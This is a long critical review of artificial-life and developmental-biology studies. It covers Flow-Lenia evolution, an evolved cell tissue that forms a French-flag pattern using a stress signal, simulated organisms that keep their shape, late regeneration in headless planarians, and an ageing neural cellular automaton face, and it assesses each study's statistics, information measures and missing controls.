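The origin of a goal may not settle whose goal it is. Natural selection also favoured survival in animals because it led to offspring, and we still say that animals try to survive. But a living thing has to do something to stay alive, such as finding food. In ordinary Lenia, the growth function adds and removes material without using up any resource, so a pattern doesn't have to obtain anything from its surroundings. Its cells do depend on one another, which partly meets the self-maintenance test.

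### Evolution without a fitness function

Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) changed Lenia's rule in *Flow-Lenia* so that the total mass stays constant. Growth creates or destroys material in Lenia, but in Flow-Lenia material flows toward places where the growth value is higher and spreads out where it becomes too concentrated. When they ran the same 105 random rules in both systems, Lenia mostly produced empty grids or patterns that spread everywhere, while Flow-Lenia mostly produced compact patterns.

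Mass can't vanish in a collision in Flow-Lenia, so survival is less of an achievement there than in Lenia. A simple evolutionary algorithm was enough to find Flow-Lenia patterns that get through obstacles, but Plantec and colleagues caution against a direct comparison with Lenia for this reason.

Flow-Lenia also lets material carry part of its own rule. Each bit of material has a set of numbers that determines how strongly each kernel affects it, so patterns with different rules can share a grid. When material with different numbers flows into the same cell, the program picks one set at random, with better odds for the larger inflow, and everything in the cell adopts it. A pattern can therefore grow by converting its neighbours' material to its own numbers.

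The researchers started with 64 patterns, mutated small patches of the grid at random, and ran each simulation for 500,000 steps without a fitness function. Some sets of numbers spread and others died out. Plotted over time, the surviving sets formed branching trees. The number of different sets rose quickly and then levelled off. Raising the mutation rate increased this number less than proportionally.

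Plantec and colleagues also tried two harsher worlds. In one, the program kept removing material in some places and adding new random patterns in a corner. In the other, patterns steadily lost mass and had to replace it by absorbing food or converting other patterns. They expected more evolution in both, which they measured partly by how much mass each set of numbers held and for how long, and partly by how sharply its share of the population rose.

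Both harsher worlds had higher raw scores than the plain one, but their total mass could change, which affects the scores. After dividing by total mass, the plain world scored highest on average, the world with food nearly caught up by the end, and the world with constant removal scored much lower.

Plantec and colleagues see the branching trees as a clear sign that some sets of numbers are fitter than others. But chance could produce similar trees, since lineages that mutate and die out at random also branch. Even without selection, limited space could keep the number of sets from growing in proportion to mutation. A control run in which the numbers had no effect on a pattern's behaviour would help distinguish selection from chance.

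If selection is at work, these runs support the claim that survival is the patterns' own goal better than Hamon and colleagues' search does, because no person chose which patterns to keep. The world with food also gives patterns a need, since a pattern that absorbs nothing shrinks away. It is less clear what is surviving, because the researchers count any two sets of numbers as different species, however slightly they differ, and they often saw stable structures that looked like one individual but contained material with several sets. Such a structure can keep its shape while one set of numbers inside it replaces another.

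## An evolved tissue that forms three stripes

No person decided which patterns to keep in Flow-Lenia's long runs, but Pio-Lopez and colleagues decided in advance what colour each cell in the striped tissue should end up. To judge their claim that forming the stripes became the tissue's own goal, we have to separate what evolution produced from what the program already contained.

### The French flag problem

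The stripes are blue, white and red, after a puzzle that the biologist Lewis Wolpert published in 1968. He asked how a tissue of identical cells can divide itself into three equal regions in the right order. Sharpe, in *Wolpert's French Flag* (2019), stresses that Wolpert meant the flag as a problem, not as a model of how tissues solve it. A flag has no fixed size, so a full solution has to keep the proportions right in tissues of any size. A piece cut from the tissue should also be able to re-form the whole flag.

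Wolpert described two solutions. In the famous one, the level of a substance called a morphogen falls steadily from one end of the tissue to the other, and each cell takes its colour from the local level. *From genes to patterns* explains that in real tissue, different concentrations of a morphogen switch on different genes.

In the other solution, which has no gradient, cells of each colour produce their own substance. Each substance spreads so fast that its level is the same everywhere and reflects the size of that colour's region. A cell on the border between two regions switches to the colour whose substance is scarcer, so the border moves until the regions are equal. No cell has information about where it is. In both solutions, something from outside has to fix which end is blue and which is red.

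Each cell in the simulated tissue takes its colour from the level of a morphogen and also receives a number for the size of its region. The program gets this number by counting the cells, whereas Wolpert's cells had to sense size chemically. Pio-Lopez and colleagues also kept the number of cells fixed, so their simulation doesn't test whether the stripes keep their proportions in a larger sheet.

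### Inside each cell

A cell with up to 5 morphogen molecules is red, one with 5 to 10 is white, and one with more than 10 is blue. All cells start blue. They exchange molecules through gap junctions, which in real tissue are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. The study's preprint, *The scaling of goals via homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2022), outlines the program. In this outline, the number of molecules that pass is the number sent multiplied by how far each of the two cells has opened its channel. If a cell sends four molecules through a fully open channel and its neighbour's channel is half open, two arrive, and the sender loses two.

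The total number of molecules is fixed, so the tissue can't make a red stripe just by getting rid of them. The cells start with more than 10 each, so the average stays above 10. If the red cells end with at most 5 and the white cells with at most 10, the blue cells must hold more than 15 on average. Blue has no upper limit, so the blue stripe can store the surplus. Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe the blue stripe as a reservoir from which molecules also diffuse back toward the other stripes.

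At each step, each cell's copy of the neural network receives 11 numbers:

| Input | Numbers | Does it carry information about the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Morphogen molecules in the cell | 1 | No |
| Energy, now and one step ago | 2 | Yes, because the program feeds cells according to how well their stripe matches the target |
| Stress, now and one step ago | 2 | Only if the evolved networks release stress in response to errors |
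| Colour, now and one step ago | 2 | No |
| Size of the connected patch of the cell's colour | 1 | No |
| Percentage by which that patch differs from the size of a stripe | 1 | Yes |
| Similarity to neighbouring cells | 1 | No |
| A constant, 0.5 | 1 | No |

The network sets how many morphogen molecules the cell sends, how much it releases of a "stress" molecule and a stress-reducing molecule, and how far it opens its channels in each of the four directions. The stress and stress-reducing molecules act on the cell itself as well as its neighbours, and the program keeps each cell's stress between 0 and 100.

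The name "stress" is a little misleading, because the molecule has no effect of its own on a cell's colour or health. It is a spare communication channel that affects what a cell does only if the network evolves to respond to it. The name comes from Levin's framework. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes stress as a system's response to a gap between its present state and a set point, and proposes that parts which spread their stress to one another can work on a shared problem. The simulation could show whether networks would evolve to use the channel in this way.

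A cell starts with 70 units of energy and loses 0.8 at every step, plus 0.25 when it changes colour. It dies when it has none left, so a cell that earned nothing would die at step 88. In the preprint's outline, the program looks up each cell's energy reward from its position.

This reward gives the cells information about their position. The whole sheet starts out blue, so the cells in the first third are already the right color and earn energy. The cells in the other two thirds earn little or nothing, and their energy falls. No cell receives its coordinates, but a steady fall in energy is a reliable sign that a cell isn't in the third that should be blue.

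### How the network evolved

A sheet that stayed blue for all 100 steps of a trial would have a third of its cells right, so 33% is the baseline for the scores below.

The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm called ES-HyperNEAT, which changes the cell's network indirectly by mutating a smaller network that generates it. This makes large, regular networks easier to find. The algorithm also sorts the candidates into 5 to 15 "species" of similar designs and allows a species only 10 generations without improvement. Each evolutionary run tested about 87,500 candidates, at 350 per generation.

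Selection acted on whole sheets. The cells in a sheet all had the same network, so they did not compete with each other, and a network that starved some cells could still score well if the rest had the right colours. The fitness function didn't score survival separately, though dead cells presumably couldn't count as correct.

The tissue's network changed only between generations. During a run, the same network responds to changing inputs. The energy reward is one of the cells' inputs and determines whether they live, but it doesn't train them as they develop. Pio-Lopez and colleagues nonetheless write that the tissue "learned" to reduce its error during its lifetime in order to stay alive.

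### From a blue sheet to a flag

Most of the published results come from one evolved tissue. The researchers chose it because its stress signal had become useful and rose and fell with the tissue's state, which they considered the most biological outcome.

In a typical run, stress appears first where the white and red stripes should be, then mainly where the red one should be. Total stress rises around step 55 and falls rapidly after about step 64. By step 90 it is close to zero, and 95.1% of the cells are the right colour. The only errors are four blue cells in the red stripe. Four errors at 95.1% accuracy imply a sheet of 81 cells, presumably nine by nine, with 27 cells in each stripe. In 20 repeat runs the average score was 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.84.

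The sudden activity at step 55 is probably related to low energy. A cell that had gained no energy would by then have 26 of its 70 units left, enough for about 32 more steps. Pio-Lopez and colleagues think the network evolved to release stress at a particular energy level. They base this on the finding that starting the cells with more stress delayed the spike proportionally, although starting them with more energy would be a more direct test.

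Throughout the run, the channels facing up and right were fully open, and those facing down and left were half open. The flow is still equal both ways because a transfer depends on both cells' channels. A molecule moving right leaves through a fully open channel and enters through a half-open one, and a molecule moving left does the opposite.

The sheet starts uniform, every cell has the same network, and the two edges are alike, so the channels can't have put the blue stripe on the left. The only apparent difference between left and right is that the program rewards blue cells on the left with energy. This reward therefore seems to distinguish left from right, as the ends of the tissue do in Wolpert's model.

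### Damage and random starts

At step 110, ten steps after the end of the period scored during selection, the researchers turned the last two columns of the red stripe white. If the sheet is nine cells wide, that is two thirds of the stripe. Stress rose, the red stripe was correct again within 10 steps, and stress fell. A few blue cells appeared in the white stripe during the repair. At step 200, the tissue again matched 95.1% of the target.

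The significance of this repair depends on whether the researchers changed the molecules in the cells or only the cells' colours. A cell's colour follows from its morphogen level, so if they changed only the colours, the next update would have restored them without any help from neighbouring cells. The repair took several steps and produced new errors elsewhere, which suggests that they changed the molecules too, but a description of how the damage altered the molecules would settle the question.

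The tissue also survived smaller changes, from two cells upward. When the researchers turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue began to adapt but died at step 200. It did less well when the cells started with random colours. Pio-Lopez and colleagues compare this to real embryos, which start as a mass of similar cells. A simpler explanation is that selection had only tested uniform blue sheets. In Nagel's terms, the tissue shows persistence after moderate damage, but its plasticity is limited.

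The researchers did not select for repair, as they emphasize, but the program kept feeding cells according to the target and giving them their size error after step 100. A network that responds to these signals while the flag is forming can respond to them again after the flag is damaged. Other evolved tissues have also become better at repair as a side effect. *The impact of cellular characteristics on the evolution of shape homeostasis* (2015) describes an earlier French flag simulation in which networks that evolved with random variation in protein production also coped better with wounds.

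### Blocking and adding stress

Pio-Lopez and colleagues tested whether stress had any effect by holding it at zero throughout a run, as a strong anti-anxiety drug might. At step 90 the featured tissue matched only 82.8% of the target, and at step 99 the cells in the red stripe died. The average over 20 runs was 67.3%, close to the score of a tissue with two perfect stripes and one dead stripe.

This is good evidence that the featured tissue needs its stress signal. The signal makes the stripes form faster, and without it the red cells apparently gain too little energy before their supply runs out.

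In the opposite experiment, the researchers raised stress sharply across the white stripe at step 110, when the flag was almost complete. Stress began to fall at once, and for 30 steps no cell changed colour. Around step 140 a line of blue cells appeared in the white stripe, and by about step 150 stress was back at zero. Pio-Lopez and colleagues infer that stress affects cells only at certain levels. When the artificial stress had fallen far enough, cells near the edge of the stripe accumulated morphogen and turned blue.

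The false signal therefore damaged a good pattern, much as a plaque in an artery can cause a needless clot. This looks like the kind of mistake that a goal-directed system must be able to make, according to Hill and colleagues. But we can call the blue line a mistake only by comparing it with the researchers' flag, or by considering the energy that the program withholds from a spoiled stripe.

The researchers collected ten evolved tissues that scored above 90% and blocked stress in each. Seven of the ten used the stress system in some way, but only the featured tissue depended on it. Three had better average scores with stress blocked, which suggests that the signal was only noise for them.

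Across all ten tissues, the average score was 93% with stress and 91.5% without it. This small drop comes entirely from the featured tissue, which scored 94.4% with stress and 67.3% without it. The other nine averaged about 93% with stress and about 94% without it.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues reply that one in ten would be enough for natural selection to spread the trait if the trait made organisms fitter. That is right, but someone still has to show that it does.

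### A new target halfway through

The researchers tried to show this by changing the target pattern at step 60, when the tissue was still forming the old one. They also replaced every cell that died with a white cell. The ten tissues averaged 74% on the new target. The one that depended on stress scored 89.2%, while the other nine averaged 73% (standard deviation 18.6). Pio-Lopez and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0312) and conclude that stress may help tissues adapt in harmful environments.

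This comparison sets one tissue against nine. The researchers used a one-sample t-test, and their p-value comes out, to within rounding, if we treat the single tissue's score as a fixed number:

t = (89.2 − 73) / (18.6 / √9) = 16.2 / 6.2 ≈ 2.6

The calculation shows that the average of the nine tissues is probably not 89.2. It doesn't show that tissues that depend on stress do better than those that don't, because only one tissue here depends on stress and nobody knows how much such tissues vary. That tissue's score is less than one standard deviation above the average of the other nine. If we treat it as a tenth draw from the same population, the p-value is about 0.43, so a tissue could easily score this well even if stress had no effect on the score.

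A better experiment would block stress in the featured tissue while the target changes, then compare the result with the same tissue when stress isn't blocked. Replacing dead cells is another complication, because a cell that starves where the new target is white becomes correct without any signal from its neighbours.

Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tested the idea in a different model with proper comparison groups. Their black and white cells rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell is stressed if it is in the wrong place, and stressed cells move toward places where they are needed. By default, cells already in place block the way. In populations with stress sharing, a stressed cell passes its stress to the cells blocking it, and they open a temporary passage.

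On a 30-by-30 grid, the populations that shared stress formed the face perfectly after about 400 generations. After 1,000 generations, those whose cells moved without sharing stress had reached a fitness of 0.91, and those with immobile cells had reached 0.975. On a 50-by-50 grid, the populations that shared stress had done no better than those with immobile cells by generation 1,000.

These controls make the evidence for the benefit of sharing on the smaller grid much more convincing than a comparison of one tissue with nine. But Shreesha and Levin defined stress by comparing each cell with the finished face, and they also programmed sharing it to have a helpful effect. Stress in the French flag tissue had no built-in meaning, so its usefulness in even one tissue arose through evolution.

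### Does information flow through the tissue?

Pio-Lopez and colleagues also looked for communication between cells by calculating transfer entropy. This measures how much better we can predict one thing's next state if we know another thing's past as well as its own. For a single event the formula is

t = log₂ (p₂ / p₁)

where p₁ is the probability of what happened given the cell's own past colours, and p₂ is the probability given its past colours and its neighbour's stress. Suppose a cell turns white. If its own history gave this a 25% chance and its neighbour's stress made it certain, the transfer entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If knowing the neighbour's stress had lowered the chance from 50% to 25%, it would be −1 bit, meaning that the stress was misleading.

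In the featured tissue, the total transfer entropy from stress to the colours of neighbouring cells began to rise at step 55, reached almost 300 bits at step 59, and then fell to around zero. A cell's stress predicted its neighbours' colours much better than the cell's own colour. The researchers conclude that stress works mainly as a signal between cells.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues also measured transfer entropy between the stripes. Before step 60, transfer entropy from the red stripe to the white one peaked at 250 bits. Just after step 60, the larger flow was from white to red, peaking at around 450 bits. They suggest that the two regions take turns driving the changes. All values for the blue stripe were zero because its cells never changed colour.

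The researchers calculated these totals by adding up the values for every pair of cells, and there are 27 × 27 = 729 pairs between two stripes. A peak of 450 bits therefore averages about 0.6 bits per pair. Recording the colours of 27 cells, with three possible colours each, takes only about 43 bits, so the sum must count much of the same information many times over.

A more basic problem is that a cell's stress can predict its neighbour's colour change without causing it. Cells in the same stripe share an energy reward, so their energy falls together. If low energy makes one cell release stress and makes its neighbour change colour a step later, the first cell's stress will predict the neighbour's change even if no signal passes between them. The calculation takes the neighbour's past colours into account, but not its energy.

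*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows that transfer entropy can mislead even when one thing does affect another. In its example, X is a series of coin flips written as 0s and 1s. Each new value of Y is 1 if the last X and the last Y were different, and 0 if they were the same. Neither the last X nor the last Y alone helps to predict the new Y, but together they predict it perfectly. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one full bit, although that bit comes from X and Y in combination. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject the interpretation that information has moved from one place to another.

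A second measure, active information storage, is the amount of information a cell's own past provides about its next state. It fell in the white and red stripes while stress was rising. Pio-Lopez and colleagues connect this with a definition of stressors as unpredictable events, and say that the tissue used stress when memory no longer helped predict the future. But a cell that changes after being blue for 55 steps is bound to be hard to predict from its own history, so the measure would fall at that moment in any tissue that formed stripes after a long wait, with or without a stress signal.

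Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, are more cautious about a related system, a neural cellular automaton that grows and repairs a picture of a lizard. They found transfer entropy pointing inward near a wound and outward further away, and they treat this as a description of what predicts what, not as evidence of direct causal transmission. To find out what repair depends on, they suppressed small changes in cells beyond a certain distance from the damage, which made recovery significantly worse. The best evidence that stress has an effect in the striped tissue also comes from an intervention, the experiment that blocked it.

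One of Pio-Lopez and colleagues' information results does bear on whether the flag is the tissue's goal or the program's. Transfer entropy from energy to colour peaked first, around step 55, and transfer entropy in the other direction caught up later. They describe this as information coming down from the level of the whole anatomy. But the program, not the tissue, calculates the energy reward by comparing each stripe with the target, so the result also fits a simpler description in which the program's feedback sets off the changes.

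### How the target gets in

The target pattern enters the model through the fitness function, the energy reward and the size error. Pio-Lopez and colleagues write that they wanted a long-range reward to drive the process "without having to pre-specify each cell's correct final state". They succeeded in the sense that no cell receives its correct colour as an input. But the fitness function needs a list of the correct colours to count correct cells, and the energy reward depends on the same target.

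The programmers supplied four of the five parts of a feedback system: the set point, the sensor, the error detector and the effectors, which are the channels and the molecules that pass through them. Evolution supplied the controller, which turns an error into a command.

Building the controller was still an achievement. Low energy indicates that a cell's stripe is wrong, but not how to correct it. At the start, the cells in the white and red regions are all blue and low on energy, but a single network has to make one group stop at white and the other continue to red. It also has to move surplus molecules from the red end past the white stripe without turning the white cells blue, and do all this before the cells starve.

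A simple strategy might partly achieve this. Suppose cells send away molecules while their energy is falling and stop when it recovers. Cells in the white region would stop once they had turned white, because their stripe would start to gain energy. Cells in the red region would also turn white, but they would gain no energy from it and would continue until they were red. Nobody has shown that the evolved network works like this, but cells using this strategy could reach the right colours by trial and error without storing the flag, provided that the program keeps checking the result.

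In real bodies, as in the model, a cell's energy supply depends partly on how well larger structures work. A cell in a badly formed organ may get too little blood, for example, even though no cell contains a plan of the organ. A defender of the body-level goal could fairly cite this similarity to the energy reward. But a blood shortage has a physical cause, such as a blocked vessel, whereas the program compares the tissue with a stored flag. A malformed stripe would not harm a cell if the programmers hadn't made the cell's energy depend on the flag.

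### Control runs

Several additional runs would separate what the evolved network contributes from what the program contributes:

| Control run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Keep the fitness function but give every cell enough energy at all times | Whether cells can form the stripes without a need for energy |
| Remove the size error from the network's inputs | Whether the program has to measure the stripes for the cells |
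| Select for the number of living cells instead of the number of correct colours | Whether the need for energy is enough to make stripes evolve |
| Let the flag form, fix every cell's energy and size error at their current values, and then damage the red stripe | Whether the tissue can repair the pattern without the program's feedback |
| Let the flag form, then reward a different pattern without replacing dead cells | Whether the tissue keeps its flag or follows the energy |

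The first run would probably succeed, because evolved tissues have formed the flag without an energy reward. *Robust Multi-Cellular Developmental Design* (2007) describes an early simulation by Julian Miller in which cells grew from a single cell and communicated by leaving chemicals for their neighbours. Small evolved logic circuits controlled the cells, which matched nearly 95% of a 12-by-9-cell flag. That is about as good as Pio-Lopez and colleagues' result, though the two models differ too much for a close comparison. Miller's result still means that forming a flag isn't by itself evidence that a cell's need for energy has grown into a larger goal.

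Without the energy reward, nothing in Pio-Lopez and colleagues' own model would distinguish the left end of the sheet from the right, so a flag and its mirror image would be equally likely. To make the first run fair, the researchers would need to make the ends different, for example by adding a column of permanently blue cells at one end.

The changed-target experiment is already an imperfect version of the last run. The featured tissue matched 89.2% of a pattern it had never been selected for. To interpret this, we would need to know how closely an ordinary French flag matches the new target. If that match is much lower, the tissue was following the energy reward and had no lasting tendency to form the French flag. It would then resemble a thermostat that works at any setting, where the setting is the program's target.

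The run that holds the energy and size error constant matters most for deciding where the goal is stored. If the tissue still repaired the red stripe, the pattern would have to be an attractor of the evolved network itself, just as a moving pattern's shape is an attractor of Lenia's rule. If it didn't, the tissue could correct errors only while the program reported them.

Selecting only for cell survival would test the claim that cells' need for energy can scale up into a goal of the tissue. In the published runs, selection for the flag and the need for energy both favored stripes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If stripes still evolved under selection for survival alone, the need for energy would be enough to make the cells cooperate. The programmers would still have chosen stripes as the condition for feeding the cells, and a different condition would presumably have produced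 a different pattern.

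## Maintenance, repair and ageing after development

The striped tissue was scored over only 100 steps during selection, but a real body has to last much longer than it takes to grow. Building a form and keeping it may require different abilities, since a network that turns a blue sheet into three stripes could go on changing it afterwards. Researchers can test whether a form lasts by running the simulation beyond the scored period.

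### Selection for keeping a shape

In *The Evolution of Robust Development and Homeostasis in Artificial Organisms*, Basanta, Miodownik and Baum (2008) selected digital organisms directly for maintaining their form. The organisms grow from a single cell in a cube of 50 × 50 × 50 sites, without a neural network. Every cell has the same 100 rules, each of which favours or opposes one action (dividing, moving or dying) under a certain condition. The condition may concern the cell's neighbours, how often it has divided, or how many steps have passed since the start. If several rules apply at once, the cell follows the majority.

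The fitness function compared each organism's shape at steps 50, 100 and 150 and rewarded small differences. It also favoured compact, connected bodies that stayed inside the cube. There was no target pattern, so an organism could keep whatever shape it had reached by step 50. Shape was measured by a set of statistics, such as how often two occupied sites lie a given distance apart, so a body and its mirror image counted as the same shape.

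Organisms that grew and then held their form evolved in 7 of 36 runs, but none of 36,000 random rule sets produced one. These organisms kept their shape in different ways. In organism 11, cells stopped dividing and dying once the body was complete. In organism 17, cells kept dividing and dying at high, balanced rates. Organism 18 had a stable base and an upper part constantly replenished by new cells from below.

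At step 100 the researchers shot holes through the bodies, removing at least about 5% of the cells. None of the organisms had been wounded during their evolution, yet each of these types healed within about 30 steps, even the one whose cells had stopped dividing. The layered organism 18 recovered best from surface damage. It regrew after losing most of its cells from the top, but when the researchers removed its base, the remaining cells dwindled and disappeared. Human skin has a similar layout, with stem cells at the bottom, and a similar weakness.

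Repair improved over the generations. A generation 3 ancestor of organism 18 had much the same shape but healed poorly. One rule, number 67, makes a cell divide in a fixed direction if it has exactly seven neighbours on its west side. By generation 30, deleting this rule hardly affected normal growth but impaired healing, because cells at the edge of a wound used it.

Basanta and colleagues think that such rules spread because they keep the body stable against mutation, which disturbs it in every generation, and that they also happen to help against injury. On average, deleting one rule changed the body's shape one-eighth as much at generation 30 as at generation 3. A few rules account for much of this difference, and leaving out the four most influential reduces it to about threefold.

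These organisms were therefore selected for keeping a shape, and wound repair was a by-product. The wounds also came during the period that the fitness function covered. Several of the most important rules make cells die only during a fixed period. If that period ended soon after step 150, births would presumably outnumber deaths and the body would lose its form. Longer runs would show whether this happens.

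### The striped tissue over 1,000 steps

Pio-Lopez and colleagues ran the striped tissue for 1,000 steps, ten times as long as any run scored during selection. The featured run ended at 96.3% of the target, which they describe as even better than the 95.1% reached during development, though the difference is one cell in a sheet of 81.

The average over 20 runs was worse, falling from 94.4% at the end of development to 87.7%, while the standard deviation rose from 0.84 to 13. A spread this wide means that some runs did far worse than the featured one. For example, the figures would roughly fit if 16 runs had stayed at 94.4% and the other four had each lost a whole stripe, though other mixtures are possible.

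After a long quiet period, stress in the featured tissue rose suddenly and unexpectedly at step 285, and again at steps 322, 395 and 896. Each time, the pattern moved away from the flag and then returned to it, although no one had disturbed the tissue. Pio-Lopez and colleagues trace these episodes to a few misplaced blue cells. The ordinary activity that tended to remove these cells sometimes moved the tissue far enough from the flag to trigger a larger correction.

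They regard this as delayed gratification, an ability that Zhang and colleagues attributed to lists that sort themselves. The label fits poorly here, because a detour should lead somewhere better, and the flag improved by only one cell after four detours.

The long quiet periods are still unexplained. The program shuffles the order in which cells act at every step, so small random differences could build up. Cells in a slightly faulty stripe also receive a little less energy than cells in a perfect one, and this very small deficit could take hundreds of steps to bring them down to the level at which they release stress. A plot of each cell's energy before the spikes would help to decide between the two explanations.

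### Headless flatworms

The sudden remodelling led Pio-Lopez and colleagues to ask whether living tissue that looks finished might also change much later. They studied planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. They cut pieces from just in front of the tail of *Dugesia japonica* and kept them for three days in a drug that blocks ERK, a signal that helps start regeneration. The pieces healed into headless worms. Biologists had assumed this form was permanent, but few had watched such worms for long.

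The researchers followed 181 headless worms until they died. Of these, 22% changed their form more than four weeks after the cut, mostly between weeks 4 and 10, though some began to grow a head as late as week 18. The changes fell into four groups:

| Outcome | Share of the worms that changed | Share of all 181 worms |
|---|---|---|
| A normal worm with one head | 61% | 13% |
| A head at the rear wound after the worm had split in two | 18% | 4% |
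| A growth on the side, without a head | 11% | 2% |
| A growth on the back or belly, without a head | 10% | 2% |

The other 78% stayed headless and shrank, because a worm without a head cannot eat. Only about one worm in eight returned to the normal form.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues call the change in the worms very similar to the change in the model. Both systems changed suddenly after a long quiet period, but in different ways. The model's striped tissue left a nearly correct pattern and then returned to it, while the worms left a stable abnormal form and some ended up with another. The similarity is too weak to support the model's account of why remodelling starts.

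An injury may also have played a part in some worms. Owlarn, Klenner and colleagues (2017), in *Generic wound signals initiate regeneration in missing-tissue contexts*, used a drug to block ERK in a different species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*. Tail pieces showed no regrowth 18 days after the researchers removed the drug. A simple cut that removed no tissue then triggered regeneration of a complete head, even after 58 days, so the tails had kept the ability to make a head but needed a wound to start. In an intact worm, the same kind of cut just heals.

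The worms that grew a head at the rear had split in two, which creates a wound, an ordinary trigger for regrowth. The researchers did not injure the other worms, though they could have missed a small scrape. *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx* reports that blocking ERK prevented regrowth for up to 70 days in worms that had lost much of the front of the body. By 70 days, most of the late changes among the 181 worms had already happened. The species, the drug or the size of the missing part might explain the difference.

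*Formation and Spontaneous Long-Term Repatterning of Headless Planarian Flatworms* attributes the late recovery to Wnt/β-catenin signalling, which helps determine which end of a planarian becomes the head. It also describes the head-to-tail axis of headless worms as probably unstable. If the axis drifts until one end becomes head-like, late changes would occur at unpredictable times without an internal clock.

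The worms had lost their brains but kept the nerve cords that run along the belly, and a new brain began as a cluster of nerve tissue at the front end of the cords. The experiment is evidence about how late regeneration can start, but it doesn't settle whether a body without a nervous system could regenerate this late.

### A simulated face that loses its eyes

A later model gave the opposite result from the striped tissue. Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025), in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, evolved a neural cellular automaton that forms a smiley face on a 16-by-16 grid. Each cell has four numbers. The largest of the first three determines whether the cell is background, face or organ, meaning part of an eye or the mouth. The fourth is free for the cells to use as a signal. At every step

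new state = old state + action + noise

The cell's network receives only the states of the cell and its neighbours, and outputs an action between −1 and 1 for each number. The random noise has an amplitude of 0.125. The evolving genome includes the network's weights and a separate starting state for every cell on the grid.

Selection scored the first 35 steps:

score = (2 × correct cells at step 35 − 256) + bonus − penalty

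The bonus grows with the number of steps at which the whole face is correct. The penalty is meant to stop evolution from settling on tissues that do nothing, and it grows with the number of steps at which no cell changes type. The evolved network completed the face after about 20 steps and held it until step 35. The cells don't receive their score or age as input.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues then ran this network 50 times for 1,500 steps. In runs that scored close to the average, one eye disappeared around step 600 or 700, and both had gone by about step 900. Some runs lost the mouth, and one run kept a recognizable face for an exceptionally long time. The outline of the face was very robust. They call the decline ageing.

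The falling score exaggerates the decline because the penalty for standing still adds up, so even an intact, unchanging face loses points. Tissues that the researchers later repaired settled at about 200 out of a maximum of 256, a gap they attribute to this penalty. The loss of eyes is better evidence of decay than the score.

The usual noise of 0.125 was present throughout these runs, so when Pio-Lopez and colleagues say that ageing emerges "even without noise or programmed degeneration", they can only mean without extra noise. All 50 runs had the same network and starting state, so only noise could make one run lose an eye that another kept. Switching the noise off at step 35 would show whether the eyes disappear without it.

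The researchers also introduced faults that grew worse over 1,000 steps:

| Fault | When the pattern broke down | How bad the fault was by then |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rises from 0 to 1 | Steps 380 to 400 | Three times the usual noise |
| Cells increasingly fail to act | About step 800 | Cells acted in fewer than 1% of steps |
| Channels to neighbours close | About step 500 | Half the channels had closed |
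| Network weights change at random | At no common time; most runs kept a good pattern to the end | Varied between runs |

They conclude that such faults speed up ageing but don't cause it. The third row also suggests that at step 500, long after the last step scored for selection, the cells were still using their neighbours' states to maintain the face.

### Measuring the decline

Pio-Lopez and colleagues followed the decline with transfer entropy and active information storage, the two measures they had used on the striped tissue, and with a third that they call spatial entropy:

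H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of cells of each type. If half the cells are background, 40% face and 10% organ, H is about 1.36 bits. If half the organ cells turn into face cells, H falls to about 1.23. The measure therefore changes when an eye is lost, but despite its name it doesn't depend on where the cells are, so scrambling the whole face would leave it unchanged.

The study's summary links ageing to rising active information storage and transfer entropy. But in the ordinary runs, both measures fell on average as the eyes disappeared. They rose mainly when the researchers added severe faults, so they track sudden collapse better than the slow ageing the study is about.

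After an eye had vanished, active information storage stayed high at the place where it had been, and this happened in every case. Pio-Lopez and colleagues interpret this as a memory of the lost organ in the tissue. The way the measure works suggests a simpler explanation. For a single step it equals

log₂ (p(next state, given the past) / p(next state))

Suppose a cell belongs to an eye for 500 steps and to the face for the next 500. After the change, its past predicts its next state almost perfectly, but it is a face cell for only half of the whole run, so the value is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. For a cell that was a face cell throughout, the value is log₂(1 / 1), or zero.

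In the striped tissue, the probabilities seem to come from each cell's own history, since cells that never changed colour scored zero. If the same is true of the tissue that had eyes, the place where an eye used to be will stand out automatically. The trace would be in the researchers' record of the cell, and the cell itself might contain nothing about the eye. To test for a real memory, the researchers could check whether the tissue's state at a single late step is enough to work out where the eyes had been.

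### Restoring the organs

The researchers also tried to restore the eyes and mouth. Whenever fewer than 60% of an organ's cells had the right type, they reset some of its cells to their states at the start of development and erased those cells' internal memory.

Resetting the whole organ worked badly because the organ reappeared and dissolved again within about 25 steps, so the researchers had to keep repeating the treatment. Resetting only the cells of the wrong type worked much better, and roughly 5 to 15 interventions kept a face in good condition for 1,000 steps. When the researchers also corrected wrong cells in the tissue around the eyes, five or six interventions were enough on average, and sometimes one or two.

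Pio-Lopez and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to regenerate lies dormant and that the right signal can reactivate it. The result gives this some support, since the network usually completed the organ even though it had never been given a mature face with a few newly reset cells. The face must therefore attract at least some nearby states.

But the treatment supplied a lot of information. The program compared the tissue with the target face to find the wrong cells, then gave each one a starting state that had evolved for that position on the grid. The organs were usually only partly gone, because the program intervened as soon as the score fell below 60%. Since a reset erases a cell's memory, no memory inside the reset cells could have guided the repair. Giving every wrong cell the same neutral state would be a fairer test of what the tissue can do by itself.

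### Why one tissue lasts and another decays

| | Layered organisms (2008) | Striped tissue (2023) | Face (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection scored | An unchanged shape from step 50 to step 150 | Correct colours within 100 steps | A correct face within 35 steps |
| What the cells receive about a target while running | Nothing, as there is no target | Energy and a size error, at every step | Nothing |
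| Source of randomness | None | The order in which cells act | Noise in every cell's state |
| Later behaviour | Healed wounds made at step 100 | 87.7% correct on average after 1,000 steps | Gradual loss of eyes, sometimes the mouth |

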